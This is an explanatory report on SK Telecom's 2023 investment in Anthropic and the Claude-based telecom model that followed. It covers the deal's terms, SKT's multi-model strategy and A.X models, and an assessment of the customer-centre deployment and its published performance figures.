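# SK Telecom's investment in Anthropic and their telecom language model

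## What did SK Telecom and Anthropic agree in 2023?

In August 2023 SK Telecom (SKT), South Korea's largest mobile carrier, invested $100 million in Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and the two agreed to build a language model for the telecom industry. They planned to adapt Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, to handle phone companies' work in several languages. SKT also planned to share the model with carriers abroad and to sell Claude to businesses in Korea.

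### The companies in mid-2023

SK Telecom (SKT) began in 1984 as Korea's first wireless operator and is part of the conglomerate SK Group. In its 2023 annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SKT reported 33.7 million wireless subscribers, including customers of smaller operators that lease its network. That was 40.7% of the Korean market, while its rivals KT and LG U+ held about 30% each. Korea already had 161 wireless subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, including tablets and other connected devices, and SKT warned investors that it expected its subscriber growth to slow. SKT had announced in November 2022 that it would become an "AI Company".

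In 2023, Anthropic was two years old and led by two siblings, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When it raised its first $124 million, Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" and listed its team's earlier work, including research on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It launched Claude in March 2023. That same month, The Information reported that the company had made very little revenue, so it depended on investors to pay for its research.

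### The $100 million and the size of the stake

SKT already owned a small stake in Anthropic through SK Telecom Venture Capital (SKTVC), its investment arm in Silicon Valley, which had put a smaller sum into the Series C funding round that Anthropic closed in May 2023. Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million in that round. The venture firm Spark Capital led it, and Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures took part. Anthropic did not name SKTVC, which was among the "others" in the announcement.

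The August investment of $100 million was in addition to this, and equalled more than a fifth of the May round. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom to develop telco-optimised LLM with AI partner Anthropic* put Anthropic's total funding at the time at about $1.5 billion. SKT announced the investment on 13 August in a Korean-language release, *SKT, 美 앤트로픽에 1억 달러 투자* (2023) ("SKT invests $100 million in US firm Anthropic"), which put the sum at about 130 billion won. The carrier called itself a strategic investor, meaning one that wants business cooperation as well as a return on its shares.

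SKT declined to reveal the size of its May investment in Anthropic or the stake it acquired, Lee reported for Reuters in *Google-backed Anthropic raises $100 million from South Korea’s SK Telecom*. In its annual report, SKT describes the deal only as a "minority equity investment".

DigitalToday, a Korean news outlet, reported in June 2026 that SKT's $100 million had bought about 2% of Anthropic, a share that new stock issues have since diluted. That figure is roughly consistent with Anthropic's valuation in 2023. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported that Spark was investing at a valuation of $4.1 billion before the new money. Adding the $450 million that the round eventually raised and SKT's $100 million gives a valuation of $4.65 billion, of which SKT's money is 2.15%.

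That calculation assumes that the valuation reported in March still held when the round closed and that SKT paid the same price in August. Neither company confirmed a price. A stake of exactly 2% would value Anthropic at $5 billion including SKT's money, which is slightly above the May level and quite possible for a company attracting so much interest. The figure of "about 2%" is therefore credible, although it is unclear whether it includes the shares that SKTVC already held.

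SKT's stake was too small to give it control of Anthropic. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined Anthropic's board in connection with the May round, but neither SKT nor Anthropic announced a seat for SKT.

### How the companies planned to adapt Claude

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it produce text. Claude is a general LLM. It can summarise a report or draft a letter, but nobody has taught it how a particular carrier handles a disputed roaming bill. Developers often close that gap by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples from one field or task. This makes the model's answers better suited to that field and costs far less than building a new model.

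Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023), published on 15 August, describes the procedure most clearly. Claude would produce responses, SKT's telecom experts would give feedback on them, and Anthropic would use the feedback to train Claude further, producing a custom version. The companies intended to use it for customer service, marketing, sales and "interactive consumer applications", presumably services such as assistants that subscribers talk to directly. Anthropic argued that a carrier has only so many experienced staff, but a model trained on their judgements can apply something like those judgements to any number of conversations.

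Anthropic did not specify what form the feedback would take. Its team had earlier researched learning from human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Experts might instead have rewritten poor answers as examples for the model to imitate. Both methods depend heavily on who judges the answers, and a carrier has staff who know from their daily work what a correct answer to a customer looks like.

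Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, was to oversee the overall direction of the customisation and the product roadmap. SK Telecom promised that the adapted model would perform better for carriers than general models, but neither company attached a performance target or delivery date to that promise. In SK Telecom's *SKM Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) in November, its finance chief told investors that a newly established company in the United States planned to release a telecom model during 2024.

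### Where the announcements differ

SKT and Anthropic described the deal in noticeably different terms, and SKT's own texts also differ from one another. SKT published a Korean release and an English one, *SKT Invests USD 100 Million in Anthropic*, which exists in two versions under that title. TelecomTV republished the longer version, and the shorter one is in SKT's newsroom.

| | SK Telecom, Korean release | SK Telecom, longer English release | SK Telecom, newsroom version | Anthropic |
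|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Korean, English, German, Japanese, Arabic, Spanish | The same six | Korean, English, Japanese, Spanish | Korean, English, Japanese, Spanish "and more" |
| Fine-tuning | Anthropic supplies SKT with tools for it | Anthropic works with SKT to fine-tune Claude | Anthropic works with SKT to fine-tune Claude | Anthropic trains Claude on feedback from SKT's experts |
| Model offered to other carriers through a shared platform | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
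| SKT sells Claude in Korea | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The difference in languages is smaller than it looks because all these lists are open-ended. SKT wrote "including" before its languages, and Anthropic wrote "and more" after its own. The omission of German and Arabic is more telling, because those languages matter most to Deutsche Telekom and to e& of the United Arab Emirates, which founded the Global Telco AI Alliance with SKT and Singapore's Singtel in July. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Invests 100 Billion KRW in US Anthropic to Strengthen AI Competitiveness* matched each of these carriers to its language when it explained the shared platform. The newsroom version lacks German, Arabic and the paragraphs about the platform. This looks like an edit to remove commitments to the alliance, perhaps to bring SKT's text into line with Anthropic's, though SKT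 appears never to have explained it.

SK Telecom probably made the edit early, because Chowdhry (2023), in *Anthropic*, was already repeating the four-language list on 18 August 2023, five days after the first announcement. SK Telecom last modified the newsroom page in June 2024, which on its own might suggest a revision made with hindsight.

It is unclear which model the companies meant to build on. Anthropic mentioned only a custom version of Claude. In the summary at the top of its Korean release, SKT described the multilingual model as based on its own Korean LLM, and its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, spoke of "combining" that LLM with Anthropic's capabilities. Fine-tuning Claude on experts' feedback does not combine it with another model. The body of the Korean release suggests a more modest plan, in which SKT would keep improving its own A.X models while developing a separate multilingual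 model with Anthropic.

If Anthropic did all the fine-tuning, SKT would need to go back to it for every revision. With its own fine-tuning tools, SKT could adapt a model to a new task or customer itself. The two descriptions are compatible, since Anthropic could have trained a first telecom version and then given SKT tools to change it further, but neither company said this happened.

The sales arrangement appeared only in Korean. SKT said it would offer both Claude and the jointly developed model to Korean companies as Anthropic's official "premier partner", and that it would compete on price. Baek's *SK Telecom invests $100. mil in US AI startup Anthropic* also reported that SKT would be responsible for attracting business customers in Korea. This gave SKT a possible source of income that did not depend on the telecom model, because Claude was already on the market.

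### What each side wanted

SKT's most basic motive was access to the technology. IEEE ComSoc's *Global Telco AI Alliance to progress generative AI for telcos* (2023) reports that shortly before the deal Jeong Seok-geun, who ran the carrier's global AI technology business, said that large technology companies dominated language models and that "telcos are struggling to secure LLM-related technology". Shares in a leading developer and a joint project offered SKT a way to secure it. SKT also argued that developing an LLM takes enormous capital and time, and that a shared telecom model would spare the other members of the alliance the expense of building their own.

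The plan also suited SKT's financial goals. Its finance chief said on the November earnings call that AI had contributed roughly 9% of revenue in 2022, and set a target of 36% by 2028. SKT could hardly reach that target by selling more phone subscriptions in a saturated market.

SKT also made safety part of its public case. It told Baek that Anthropic had "a strong safety record" and pointed to Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers give a model a written list of principles and use a second model to check its answers against them. SKT also noted that President Biden had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House in May to discuss the risks of AI. The invitation reflects prominence more than safety, and SKT cited no measurements of how Claude behaved with telecom customers. Still, a company that plans to offer a chatbot to millions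 of subscribers has good reason to care about harmful or unreliable answers.

Anthropic's stated reasons concerned the product more than the money. Dario Amodei said that industry-specific models had "high potential to create safer and more reliable deployments of AI technology". In the Korean release he called SKT an ideal partner because it had long experience in telecom and had worked on developing a Korean LLM. Anthropic did not say how it would spend the $100 million. The capital was plainly useful to a young company with little revenue, and so was a large customer willing to sell Claude in a country far from Anthropic's home market.

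The other carriers' interests were less secure, because Deutsche Telekom, e& and Singtel were the intended users of the model but the agreement was between SKT and Anthropic alone. Rogers (2023) argued in *Generative AI Watch*, an analyst's comment published that week, that SKT would have to coordinate more closely with the alliance to make sure its work with Anthropic met the members' needs.

### Terms the companies did not disclose

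Neither company published the contract, and their announcements omit several terms that would determine what the partnership was worth to each of them. Anthropic's phrase "a custom version of our LLM Claude" implies that it kept ownership of the underlying model, but the companies did not say who would own the telecom version or who could keep using the experts' feedback if the partnership ended. They also did not say whether SKT would pay Anthropic for the development work in addition to buying shares, or how they would divide income from other carriers.

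They did not mention exclusivity either, but SKT was evidently free to work with Anthropic's competitors, even on the telecom model that the August agreement covered. Later in 2023, Deutsche Telekom announced that it and SKT planned to develop the model with AI companies "such as" Anthropic and Meta, and it named Meta's Llama 2 alongside Claude 2. On the November call, SKT also listed OpenAI and the Korean firm Konan Technology among its partners, and in its annual report it wrote of developing the model with "Anthropic and other technology companies". Neither company has made public whether Anthropic was equally free to fine-tune Claude for a rival carrier, in Korea or elsewhere.

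## Why did SK Telecom use Claude alongside its own A.X models?

SKT argued that no single general model suited everything a carrier does. It therefore adapted Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and its own A.X to telecom work, intending to choose among them for each task. This multi-LLM strategy, as SKT called it, deliberately included Anthropic's competitors. SKT also expected a telecom model shared with other carriers to strengthen its position in dealings with large AI companies. A.X later took on a separate role as SKT's entry in a government programme to build Korean models and reduce reliance on foreign ones.

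### The case for several models

SKT presented the strategy at a press briefing in Seoul on 30 April 2024. It called all its telecom-adapted models "Telco LLM", whether they were based on A.X, GPT-4 or Claude. According to TelecomTV's *SK Telecom preps telco LLM launch in June*, Eric Davis, who led SKT's work with outside AI companies, argued that general models cannot meet a carrier's needs without fine-tuning on telecom data. SKT's example, reported in The Korea Times' *SK Telecom to deploy telecom-specialized LLM in June*, was the procedure for moving a phone number between carriers, which a general model may not have learned properly.

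This is a good reason to adapt a model, but it would apply equally if SKT had adapted only Claude. The case for adapting three depends on the claim that they are good at different things. SKT planned to test the adapted versions against each other and let its teams choose one "according to the situation". *SK Telecom eyes June launch for its telco-focused LLM* (Wood, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which one model assists customer care staff, another supports network operations and a third handles office administration.

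SKT spoke mostly about performance in 2024, but cost matters too, because using a large model to answer simple questions is expensive. 안 reported in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"* (2026) that Kim Tae-yoon, SKT's head of foundation models, made this point about business customers in August 2026. Kim proposed giving difficult tasks to a large model and routine ones to a lighter model.

SKT also wanted to sell its multi-model strategy. At the April briefing, it introduced an "Intelligence Platform", a software package for building applications on several models at once, and offered it to other carriers and to companies with similar needs. SKT was already using the platform to improve A. (pronounced "A dot"), its consumer assistant app.

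### What a carrier gains and pays

In May 2024 Choi Hwan-seok, SKT's head of management strategy, told investors that SKT would supply a telecom model to the Global Telco AI Alliance. He expected this to "increase our bargaining power with big tech companies", according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT "Enhancing Negotiation Power with Big Tech through Global Telco LLM"*. This is plausible, since carriers that buy together are a bigger customer than SKT alone, and a carrier with a working alternative can refuse a price rise. An alternative also lets a carrier keep its call centre running when one supplier has an outage.

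A carrier that has adapted only Claude, however, cannot switch to GPT-4 immediately, because it must first prepare and test the replacement. SKT accepted that expense for three models. The same telecom examples can help train all three, but fine-tuning one does not improve the others, and SKT must decide whether to repeat the work for each new version of Claude or GPT.

SKT's platform partly addressed this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. If price lists and procedures are kept in a document store, any of the models can use them, and staff can update a tariff without retraining a model. RAG does not remove the need to compare models, and those comparisons are less reliable than they seem.

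SKT has published different benchmark scores for the same model. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives SKT's A.X K1 model a score of 58.1 on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a test in which a model acts as a support agent and helps a simulated customer with phone problems. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), published seven months later, gives K1 a score of 86.0. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, K1's score fell from 36.0 to 26.0. Different test conditions probably explain much of the difference, since the later τ²-Bench figures come from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. A carrier choosing between models only a few points apart would have to test them under identical conditions, preferably on its own customers' questions.

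Using outside models also leaves SKT dependent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions about when to retire a version, what to charge and where to offer it. Of the three models, A.X was the only one whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, SKT held. That made A.X worth keeping even for tasks that Claude or GPT did better. SKT has not published the prices it pays, so it is unknown whether the strategy also made the outside models cheaper.

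### The model that carriers planned to share

The bargaining argument depended heavily on the alliance, which took much longer than planned to organise its model. Asia Business Daily's *Global Telecom Giants Form Elite Alliance* reported that the four founders agreed at its launch in July 2023 to develop a joint "Telco AI Platform", including LLMs. SKT and Deutsche Telekom then signed a letter of intent in Seoul for their multilingual customer service model.

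In *SK Telecom and Deutsche Telekom develop LLM for telcos*, Fulde writes that the companies planned to unveil a first version in the first quarter of 2024. One of the first services to benefit would be Ask Magenta, a Deutsche Telekom chatbot that had held more than four million customer conversations in a year and immediately resolved over a third of requests. The two models named in the letter, Claude 2 and Llama 2, offered carriers different degrees of control. A carrier could download Meta's Llama 2 and run it on its own machines, but it could use Claude only as a service from Anthropic or a cloud provider.

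In the first quarter of 2024, the carriers announced a joint venture instead of a model. SoftBank of Japan joined the original four in Barcelona in February, and the five said they would establish the venture within the year to develop telecom LLMs, Fulde (2024) reported. They signed the agreement in June. Each founder would invest the same amount, and the planned languages included Korean, English, German, Arabic and Bahasa, according to Deutsche Telekom (2024). The founders hoped to reach about 1.3 billion customers in 50 countries, but the venture still needed regulatory approval. They did not mention Claude or any other base model in the June announcement, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was still part of the plan.

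SKT announced in March 2025 that the five carriers had established the venture. SKT's chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, called the telecom LLM the venture's core project, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT-led Telecom Alliance GTAA Accelerates LLM Development* (2025). The model was therefore still under development a year after SKT and Deutsche Telekom had hoped to show a first version. There is no known evidence that the venture had released a model by December 2026, though it may have done unpublicised work.

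A shared model was probably less useful than one would expect from the customer numbers. Tariffs, contracts and procedures differ between carriers, and SKT said general models lacked knowledge of these. Every member would have had to adapt the shared model again, so the savings would have come mainly from common telecom knowledge and work on languages. SoftBank was also building its own Japanese LLMs, so it had less reason to wait for the shared model.

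Some of the same carriers have since joined a much larger effort, the Open Telco AI programme of GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. GSMA lists SKT and SoftBank as partners, alongside universities and Nvidia. It lists Deutsche Telekom and e& UAE as supporting participants. The carriers evidently still see value in pooling their work on telecom AI, whatever happened to the venture.

### A.X and the sovereign AI project

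While the alliance's model was delayed, A.X grew from a Korean LLM into a family of models. By 2025 SKT had a small language model, a model that reads images of documents, and a Korean text encoder that it used to sort documents by quality and subject. It used all of them to prepare training text for A.X K1, a far larger model.

SKT built K1 for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, in which South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT funds competing teams and eliminates some of them in successive evaluations. The company's Haein computing cluster, which opened in August 2025, has also supplied processors for the project, according to SK Telecom's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026).

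SKT developed K1 in about four months, training it from scratch rather than starting from another developer's model. K1 has 519 billion parameters, or learned weights, but uses only 33 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which keeps running costs down. SKT compared it with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. K1 scored highest on a mathematics competition, with 89.8% against 88.4% and 86.0%. In Korean, it narrowly led on KMMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but scored 48.8% on KoBALT, a test of linguistic understanding, where the other two models exceeded 59%.

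Its successor, A.X K2, came out in July 2026. It has 688 billion parameters and, like K1, uses 33 billion at a time. SKT trained K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 10 trillion for K1. From the roughly 16 trillion tokens it had collected, SKT chose the documents it rated most educational and, in later stages, most difficult. The table shows SKT's published results for both models and the best score among six other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

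| Test (scores in %) | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | Best of six other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26, competition mathematics | 91.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| KMMLU-Pro, Korean professional knowledge | 68.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents | 26.0 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom support | 86.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Terminal Bench, tasks on a computer's command line | Not given | 36.0 | 65.9 |
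| BrowseComp, web research with up to ten searches | Not given | 9.3 | 29.1 |

K2 is clearly better than K1 and is competitive in mathematics and Korean. Its lead in telecom support is too small to mean much. It came last of the seven models on the command-line and web research tests, which SKT linked to its limited training for such tasks. SKT left Claude and GPT out of this comparison, so the results cannot show which model a carrier should choose for its call centre.

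The ministry's second evaluation, in August 2026, cut the field from four teams to three. SKT, LG AI Research and the startup Upstage advanced, while Motif Technologies was eliminated despite strong results on global benchmarks, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). SKT came first with 70.6 points out of 100, followed by Upstage with 69.9 and LG with 69.0, according to 안 (2026), in *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'*.

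SKT's narrow win depended a good deal on what the ministry chose to measure. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25, according to 서's *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026). SKT scored highest on a Korean agency's benchmark, which covered areas including language, safety and reliability, and with a panel of 49 heads of AI startups. Motif led on the global benchmark with only 11.9 of 25 points, and the four teams averaged 9.48. SKT's first place was therefore a good result among Korean teams, but it did not put K2 level with the world's leading models.

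SKT was still in the competition as of the latest report. The third evaluation runs until January 2027, and SKT is working with researchers at Seoul National University and KAIST, a leading science university, to improve K2's reasoning by then, according to Edaily's *SKT, 수학 난제 풀어 독파모 추론 성능 높인다...서울대·KAIST와 협업* (2026). The government plans to select two final teams early in 2027, 박 reported in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (2026).

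### Whether A.X replaced Claude

SKT stated in both technical reports that it wanted to rely less on foreign proprietary models, and Claude is one of these. But it has aimed the large A.X models mostly at customers outside telecom. Kim named defence, public bodies and manufacturing as fields where customers run the model on their own closed systems and keep confidential data inside. SKT has already supplied K1 to the defence ministry in three compressed versions. K2 helped a KG Steel plant cut its response to equipment faults by 30%, according to *KG스틸, SKT 독자 AI모델로 설비 오류 대응 30% 줄였다* (홍, 2026).

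Claude is poorly suited to that market because Anthropic does not release its weights. SKT publishes A.X K1 and K2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies modify the models and use them commercially, as 서 noted in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (2026). The government has also chosen SKT's consortium as one of three to provide a free AI service for the whole population. Using domestic technology is a major aim of the service, which SKT planned to build around K2 and other Korean models.

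A.X therefore complemented Claude more than it replaced it, and SKT appears not to have announced that A.X took over Claude's telecom work. The two overlap in customer service, where K2's τ²-Bench score makes it a credible candidate for routine requests. However, in another SKT test, on questions about Korean manufacturing, K2's score fell from 69.0% to 41.4% when testers supplied a document containing a false claim. The five other models tested did worse, but a carrier that uses RAG to answer customers would still need to keep its documents very accurate.

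SKT also relied on outside models to develop K2. It used reference answers from an unnamed "strong external model" in one part of the training, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge whether K2 resisted harmful requests.

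## Was the telecom model built, and how well did it work?

SKT built a Korean telecom model on Claude, and its customer-service agents were using it by March 2025. The model finds answers for agents during a call and writes up the call afterwards. In an experiment run with Amazon, fine-tuning improved Claude's answers to telecom questions, but rewriting the instructions helped at least as much. SKT and Anthropic also reported much higher ratings from agents, but left out the details needed to check them. In 2026, SKT's customer centres still used AI for the same two tasks, but SKT no longer named the model.

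### How SKT trained the model

SK Telecom (SKT) described its training procedure in *SKT, ‘AI 멀티엔진’ 시동… 韓 ‘텔코LLM’ 6월 출격 예정* (2024) ("SKT starts its 'AI multi-engine'; Korean Telco LLM due in June"), a release for the April 2024 briefing. It followed the same cycle for A.X, GPT-4 and Claude.

SKT collected material on its services, membership benefits and typical customer conversations, then selected and cleaned the useful parts. The material covered Korean terms that a general model may confuse, such as those for the two usual discounts on a phone contract. Customers can take either a subsidy on the handset or a lower monthly bill. The material also included SKT's internal guidelines on AI ethics. SKT then fine-tuned each model on this data.

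The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Customer-service agents scored the model's answers for usefulness and understanding of context. Developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict such scores, because people cannot rate the millions of answers that training may require. A diagram in SKT's release shows two reward models, one that learned helpfulness from human feedback and one for safety that used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles.

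Finally, SKT tested the model's language, reasoning and telecom skills. If the model did badly at a task, such as recognising whether a caller wanted to ask about a plan or change an add-on service, SKT prepared more examples of that task and repeated the cycle. SKT's researchers also published a test for this work. *TelBench* (Lee, Arya and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare proprietary and open models on customer-service tasks.

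SKT said the Claude version had learned the ethical principles thoroughly and was good at recognising new slang, swearing and threats in Korean, which would be useful in a call centre, where some callers are abusive. SKT published no test results to support these claims.

### From the trial to daily use

At the briefing, Jung Min-young, who ran SKT's AI platform, expected to finish the models in early June and introduce them at the customer centre within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Launch Telco LLM in June*. SKT met the customer centre target with a trial, giving agents an AI search assistant on 21 October 2024. It planned to add automatic call records in December. It also introduced a separate model that reads images and sorts the documents customers send in.

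Preparation had taken about a year. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Successfully Operates AI Customer Center Beta Service* reported that SKT reorganised its internal knowledge base so that AI could search it, and that dozens of experienced agents helped create training data. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic had said that SKT's experts would provide feedback, but not what form it would take. In practice, the experts helped write examples and rated answers.

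SKT called the trial system "proprietary" and did not identify the underlying model. The model's identity became clearer in March 2025, when SKT's Eric Davis spoke at Anthropic's first official event in Korea. By then, the customer centre was using a version of Claude fine-tuned for telecom, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Innovates Customer Support with Telco LLM Based on Generative AI 'Claude'*.

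The first application helps agents during a call and relies on RAG. For example, a customer might ask whether they will keep a family discount if they move to a cheaper plan. The agent types the question in ordinary Korean, and a search program looks through SKT's documents for passages about that discount. The system gives Claude the question and those passages, and Claude writes a short answer from them. If the search finds the conditions for a different discount, Claude may write a fluent but wrong answer.

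After the call, the second application summarises the conversation, classifies its topic, lists any follow-up tasks and estimates the customer's mood. Staff still oversee the results, according to Anthropic's *SK Telecom enhances customer support for millions of Koreans with Claude*, a customer story written to promote the product. In it, Davis says SKT wanted to support rather than replace its agents, whom he describes as stressed and overwhelmed. He gives brand safety as the first reason for choosing Claude, and adds that Claude was "more relatable and creative" than other models.

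The possible time savings were useful but limited. In April 2024 SKT estimated that a typical call took about three minutes, plus at least 30 seconds to write up. Its English announcement of the trial described the write-up as "minutes-long", but the Asia Business Daily's report on the same trial gave an average of 30 seconds. If 30 seconds is right, eliminating the write-up would let an agent handle about 17% more calls, though checking the AI's summary would use up some of that gain. Faster searches could also save time during the call. SKT appears not to have published how much time agents saved.

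### The Amazon experiment

The most detailed public evidence comes from SKT's project with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. SKT used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts models from several developers and lets customers fine-tune some of them. This arrangement is closer to the plan in SKT's 2023 Korean announcement, in which SKT would receive tools to adapt Claude, than to Anthropic's, in which Anthropic would do the training.

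The team wanted Claude to use SKT's technical documents to answer questions concisely, link to the right document and write in SKT's usual style. Hong's *SK Telecom improves telco-specific Q&A by fine-tuning Anthropic’s Claude models* describes two changes to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. The team first rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every question, to specify how to format answers and cite documents. It then fine-tuned the model.

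The team compared Claude's answers with reference answers, partly by using ROUGE, a family of scores that measure shared wording. ROUGE-3 counts shared sequences of three consecutive words. For example, if the reference answer is "Restart the router and wait two minutes" and the model's answer is "Restart the router then wait two minutes", they share two of the reference's five sequences, "restart the router" and "wait two minutes", for a score of 40%. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. Here that series has six of the seven words, for a score of 86%.

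Neither score measures whether an answer is true. The wrong instruction "Restart the router and wait ten minutes" scores 60% on ROUGE-3, higher than the correct answer above, and ties with it at 86% on ROUGE-L. ROUGE is therefore a reasonable test of whether Claude had picked up SKT's style, but it is weak evidence that the information Claude gave was correct.

The table shows the published gains over the original model and prompt. The last column, calculated from those gains, shows how much fine-tuning improved on the better prompt alone. For ROUGE-3, the score was 1.581 times the baseline with fine-tuning and 1.383 times with the better prompt alone, a 14.3% improvement.

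| Measure | Better prompt | Better prompt and fine-tuning | Added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | +38.3% | +58.1% | +14.3% |
| ROUGE-L | +13.4% | +26.8% | +11.8% |
| Citation accuracy | +52.9% | +70.6% | +11.5% |

Fine-tuning helped on every measure, but the prompt alone produced half of the total gain on ROUGE-L, two-thirds on ROUGE-3 and three-quarters on citation accuracy. Fine-tuning also costs more, because it requires training data and has to be repeated for each new model, while a company can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon and reuse it with the next model.

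Much of the improvement may also have been in wording. The team also measured embedding similarity, which compares the meaning of two texts by converting each into a list of numbers, and it rose by just over 4%. This small increase is a reason not to read the 58% as a gain in correctness, though it does not show that the answers barely improved, because such scores often start high and have little room to rise.

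Hong gives only relative gains, so it is hard to judge how good the final system was. The citation figures would fit a rise from 34% of links correct to 52% with the new prompt and 58% after fine-tuning, but also a rise from 51% to 78% and then 87%. Agents could hardly trust the links in the first case but might find them useful in the second.

In SK Telecom's *With Fast-Evolving AI, Experimentation and Trials Are a Must* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said that the accuracy of the telecom model, which SKT called "TelClaude", improved by 58% after training on SKT's documentation, but he did not name the measure. If he meant the Amazon result, as the matching number suggests, the figure describes shared wording rather than accuracy, and most of the gain came from the prompt.

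### How much training data it took

A second experiment tested whether SKT needed thousands of examples written by people. The team compared three fine-tuned versions of a model with one that had not been fine-tuned. One of the three was trained mostly on synthetic examples, which Claude 3 Sonnet generated by writing new questions and answers about the documents used in the original examples.

Human evaluators ranked the four versions' answers without knowing which version had produced each one. The best answer received four points and the worst received one. The maximum score was 160, which implies 40 rankings.

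| Training examples | Score out of 160 | Average per ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 original | 114 | 2.85 |
| 500 original and 1,500 synthetic | 112 | 2.80 |
| 500 original | 85 | 2.13 |
| None | 84 | 2.10 |

Fine-tuning on 500 examples made practically no difference, but fine-tuning on 2,000 clearly helped, and it hardly mattered that Claude had written three-quarters of them. If the 40 rankings were independent and evaluators had no preference, a gap of 29 or 30 points between two particular versions would occur only about 1% of the time. The two-point gap between the top versions could easily be due to chance.

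This result supports Mann's claim that other companies can adapt Claude without "massive amounts of data". A carrier could have its staff write 500 good examples and let a model write the rest. But the experiment tested no amount between 500 and 2,000, or above 2,000, so it does not show the minimum a carrier needs or when more data stops helping. The synthetic questions also covered the same documents as the original ones, so it is unclear whether they would help with unfamiliar material.

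### What agents thought of it

The Amazon experiment was a proof of concept on technical documents, so it did not measure the system that agents used with customers. For that, the only performance figures come from SKT and Anthropic:

- Agents' ratings of the answers they received during calls rose by 34%.
- The share of low-quality answers fell by 68%.
- The quality of after-call work reached about 89% of that of human agents.

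The first figure is the most informative because Anthropic also gives the actual scores. Agents' average rating rose from 3.3 to "mid-4s", presumably out of five, and a 34% increase on 3.3 gives 4.4. Agents were therefore fairly satisfied with the new system, and they are well placed to judge whether an answer helps them on a call. However, SKT compared the new system with its previous services, and the new system combined Claude with SKT's own search program, so better search could account for much of the increase.

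Anthropic gives the second figure, 68%, as a comparison between the fine-tuned model and the base model, which would isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The Asia Business Daily instead presents it as the change at the customer centre after the model was introduced, which would include the effect of every other improvement made at the time. Either way, the number of bad answers left depends on how many there were before. A 68% reduction would leave eight poor answers in every 100 if there were 25 before, which is a lot for a busy agent to catch, but fewer than two if there were only five.

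The after-call figure means the AI's records were somewhat worse than those of human agents. SKT might sensibly accept that to save time, especially with staff checking the results. But neither company explained how it measured quality or said how many agents or answers were behind any of the three figures.

### The claim of a 35% gain over GPT-4

Davis claimed in spring 2024 that SKT's new telecom model would perform 35% better than GPT-4, according to CDO Magazine's *South Korean Telecom Major to Launch Telco-Specific LLM, to Monetize in 2024* (2024). The article names both OpenAI and Anthropic as partners and does not say what SKT had measured, so a reader could easily take the claim as evidence that the Claude version beat GPT-4.

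The number almost certainly came from SKT's work with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), published a few weeks earlier, describes how the two companies fine-tuned GPT-4 on Korean telecom conversations. Fine-tuning improved the quality of its conversation summaries by 35% over ordinary GPT-4. SK Telecom cited this post in its release for the April briefing. The claim therefore compares two versions of GPT-4 on one task and does not involve Claude.

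OpenAI also reported a 33% improvement in recognising what customers wanted and a rise in satisfaction from 3.6 to 4.5 out of five. The 4.5 is close to the score agents gave the Claude system, but the companies may have used different questions and raters. SKT could allow a direct comparison by publishing both fine-tuned models' scores on its TelBench test.

### Whether SKT still uses it

SKT was using AI at all of its customer centres by May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Improved Customer Service Quality with AI* (2026). Agents had a "real-time assistant" for questions that the automated service could not resolve, and AI classified the records after each call. Digital Today's *SKT customer service center named excellent call center for 14th straight year* (2026) describes the same functions. The two applications from the 2024 trial were evidently in routine use, but neither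 report names the model used.

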